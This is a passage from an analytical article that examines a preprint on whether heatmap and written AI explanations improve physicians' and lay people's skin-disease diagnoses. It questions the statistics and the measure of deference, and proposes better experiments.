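The preprint supports this only in part. Physicians who saw the prediction alone gained most on their first diagnosis, at 25.8 points compared with 21.6 for the heatmap group. When any of the three diagnoses counts, the heatmap group gained most, at 48.8 points compared with 45.0. Neither difference is convincing. For the first diagnosis, the 95% confidence intervals mostly overlap, running from 16.8 to 34.9 points for the prediction alone and from 12.7 to 30.5 for the heatmap. Unless the journal version contains stronger results, none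 of the explanations appears to have clearly improved on the prediction alone.

The 153 physicians were divided among four displays and two orders of presentation, so each combination had only about 19. The preprint's tables also include physicians under 18, which suggests that at least one participant entered a wrong age or wasn't a physician.

The experiment doesn't show that heatmaps make physicians more confident than the prediction alone does. Physicians' confidence rose by 2.8 points with the heatmap, which was statistically significant, and by 1.8 points with the prediction alone, which was not. But the difference between these two increases was far from significant (p = 0.57).

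### Were physicians resistant to errors?

When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the errors. Another explanation is that their accuracy was already too low to fall much, since their first diagnosis, made without the AI, was correct in only 11.5% of cases. A physician who would have missed Lyme disease anyway could accept the AI's wrong answer without becoming less accurate. A better measure would be how often physicians replaced their own diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

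The same problem affects the preprint's measure of deference. Participants count as deferential if they were correct on some images where the AI was right but on none where it was wrong. A physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time would miss both of two images 78% of the time (0.885²) and all of three 69% of the time. This physician could easily count as deferential. The measure works better for lay people, since someone who is right 69.7% of the time would miss both of two images only about 9% of the time.

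This also weakens the finding that deferential people were less accurate without the AI. Among lay people, their accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others. People who are worse at the task are more likely to miss both images that the AI got wrong, so the definition alone would produce some of this difference.

A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians offers some evidence that expertise protects against deference. After adjustment for other factors, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, although the confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 13.0 points.

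Physicians may have relied on the AI too little. With its help, their first diagnosis was correct in about 33% of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was correct in about 60%. The AI was right on about 79% of the images, so a physician who always copied its answer would have done much better. Many physicians seem to have listed the AI's diagnosis second or third. That may be sensible caution towards an unfamiliar system, but a good explanation should help people accept correct advice as well as reject wrong advice. The heatmap group had the largest gain when any of the three diagnoses counted, which might mean that physicians who see heatmaps are more willing to consider the AI's suggestion, but the difference is too small to be sure.

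### Showing the AI's answer first

The team also varied when participants saw the AI's prediction and any explanation. In half of the conditions, participants gave their own diagnosis first. In the others, the team showed them these immediately, then hid them and asked participants to reconsider.

Seeing the AI first made no significant difference to final accuracy. The estimated change was +0.5 points for lay people (interval −1.7 to 2.6) and −2.0 points for physicians (interval −9.1 to 5.0).

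The evidence for greater deference is suggestive. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points when the AI came first, but the increase was not significant for any display after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, with written explanations. In Columbia DBMI's article, Xu describes the effect as visible even among physicians and particularly strong with written explanations. But each combination had about 19 physicians, so 19 points is equivalent to three or four people, and the measure of deference has the weakness described above.

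Asking clinicians to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's output still seems sensible. It takes little time, and a clinic could use the records to count how often clinicians switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the output, which is more informative than accuracy alone.

### Explanations that name a feature

A heatmap marks a region of the image but doesn't show what is wrong there. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) describes a system that gives its reasons in text and marks the relevant regions. A dermatologist can check this kind of explanation against the image more easily than a Grad-CAM map. If the system reports an irregular border and marks the left edge of the mole, for example, the dermatologist can look at that edge and judge whether the border is irregular.

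Dermatologists were significantly more confident in their diagnoses, and trusted the system more, when the AI explained its predictions than when it didn't. However, Xu and colleagues cite the same study as agreeing with their own finding that the type of explanation made no significant difference to diagnostic performance. These results aren't evidence for ordinary Grad-CAM maps, because the study's explanations contained much more information than those maps do and were compared with unexplained predictions.

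In a later eye-tracking study, explanations did improve dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on each class), by 2.8 percentage points compared with using a standard AI. They also fixed their eyes on more points when they disagreed with the system or when the lesion was complex, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. The extra effort could be desirable, since a disagreement is a good reason to look again, but it would be a burden in a busy clinic.

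Higher confidence and trust are improvements only if they match accuracy. Suppose a dermatologist's confidence rises from 70% to 80% on every case while their accuracy stays at 70%. They were well calibrated before and are now overconfident. A heatmap would help if it raised confidence on the cases the dermatologist gets right and lowered it on the others.

Xu and colleagues measured calibration by correlating confidence with accuracy. For physicians, the correlation was 0.08 without the AI and 0.49 with written explanations. Among lay people, written explanations weakened the correlation when the AI was wrong. The team combined the heatmap group with the other groups that had no written explanation, so these results don't show how heatmaps affect calibration.

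### A warning or false reassurance

A heatmap could show a clinician that the model is responding to a ruler or to plain skin, and the clinician could then discount the prediction. It could also highlight the lesion and make a wrong prediction look well founded. Both can happen with the same system, so the heatmap's overall effect depends on how often each occurs.

In a hypothetical example, a model is right on 800 of 1,000 cases. Its heatmaps miss the lesion in 10% of those cases and in 30% of the 200 it gets wrong.

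| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map on the lesion | 720 | 140 | 84% |
| Map off the lesion | 80 | 60 | 57% |
| All cases | 800 | 200 | 80% |

A heatmap that falls outside the lesion is a warning here, because it lowers the chance that the prediction is right from 80% to 57%. But a clinician who rejected every such prediction would reject 80 correct predictions along with 60 wrong ones, so it is better to examine those cases more closely.

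A map that highlights the lesion is much less informative. It raises the chance that the prediction is right only from 80% to 84%, and 140 of the 200 wrong predictions also have such a map. If seeing the lesion highlighted makes clinicians nearly certain, the heatmap does harm even though it contains some information. Before showing maps to clinicians, a developer could fill in this table for the real model, using cases with known diagnoses, and train clinicians with the results.

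The experiment by Xu and colleagues gives some reason to think people could act on a good warning from a heatmap. Participants did better than the AI mainly on images with atypical signs or unexpected features, where a map that marked the distracting feature might help. But the team didn't select cases in which the heatmap fell on an artefact, so the experiment can't show whether clinicians notice when this happens or how they respond.

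A more direct experiment would show clinicians both right and wrong predictions, with the heatmap on the lesion in some cases of each kind and on an artefact in others. A control group would see fake heatmaps, such as a red spot that software places on every lesion without using the model. If clinicians trusted the fake maps as much as the real ones, their trust would come from the maps' appearance alone. If they rejected more wrong predictions with the real maps than with the fake ones, but no more right ones, the real maps would be giving them useful information about the model.
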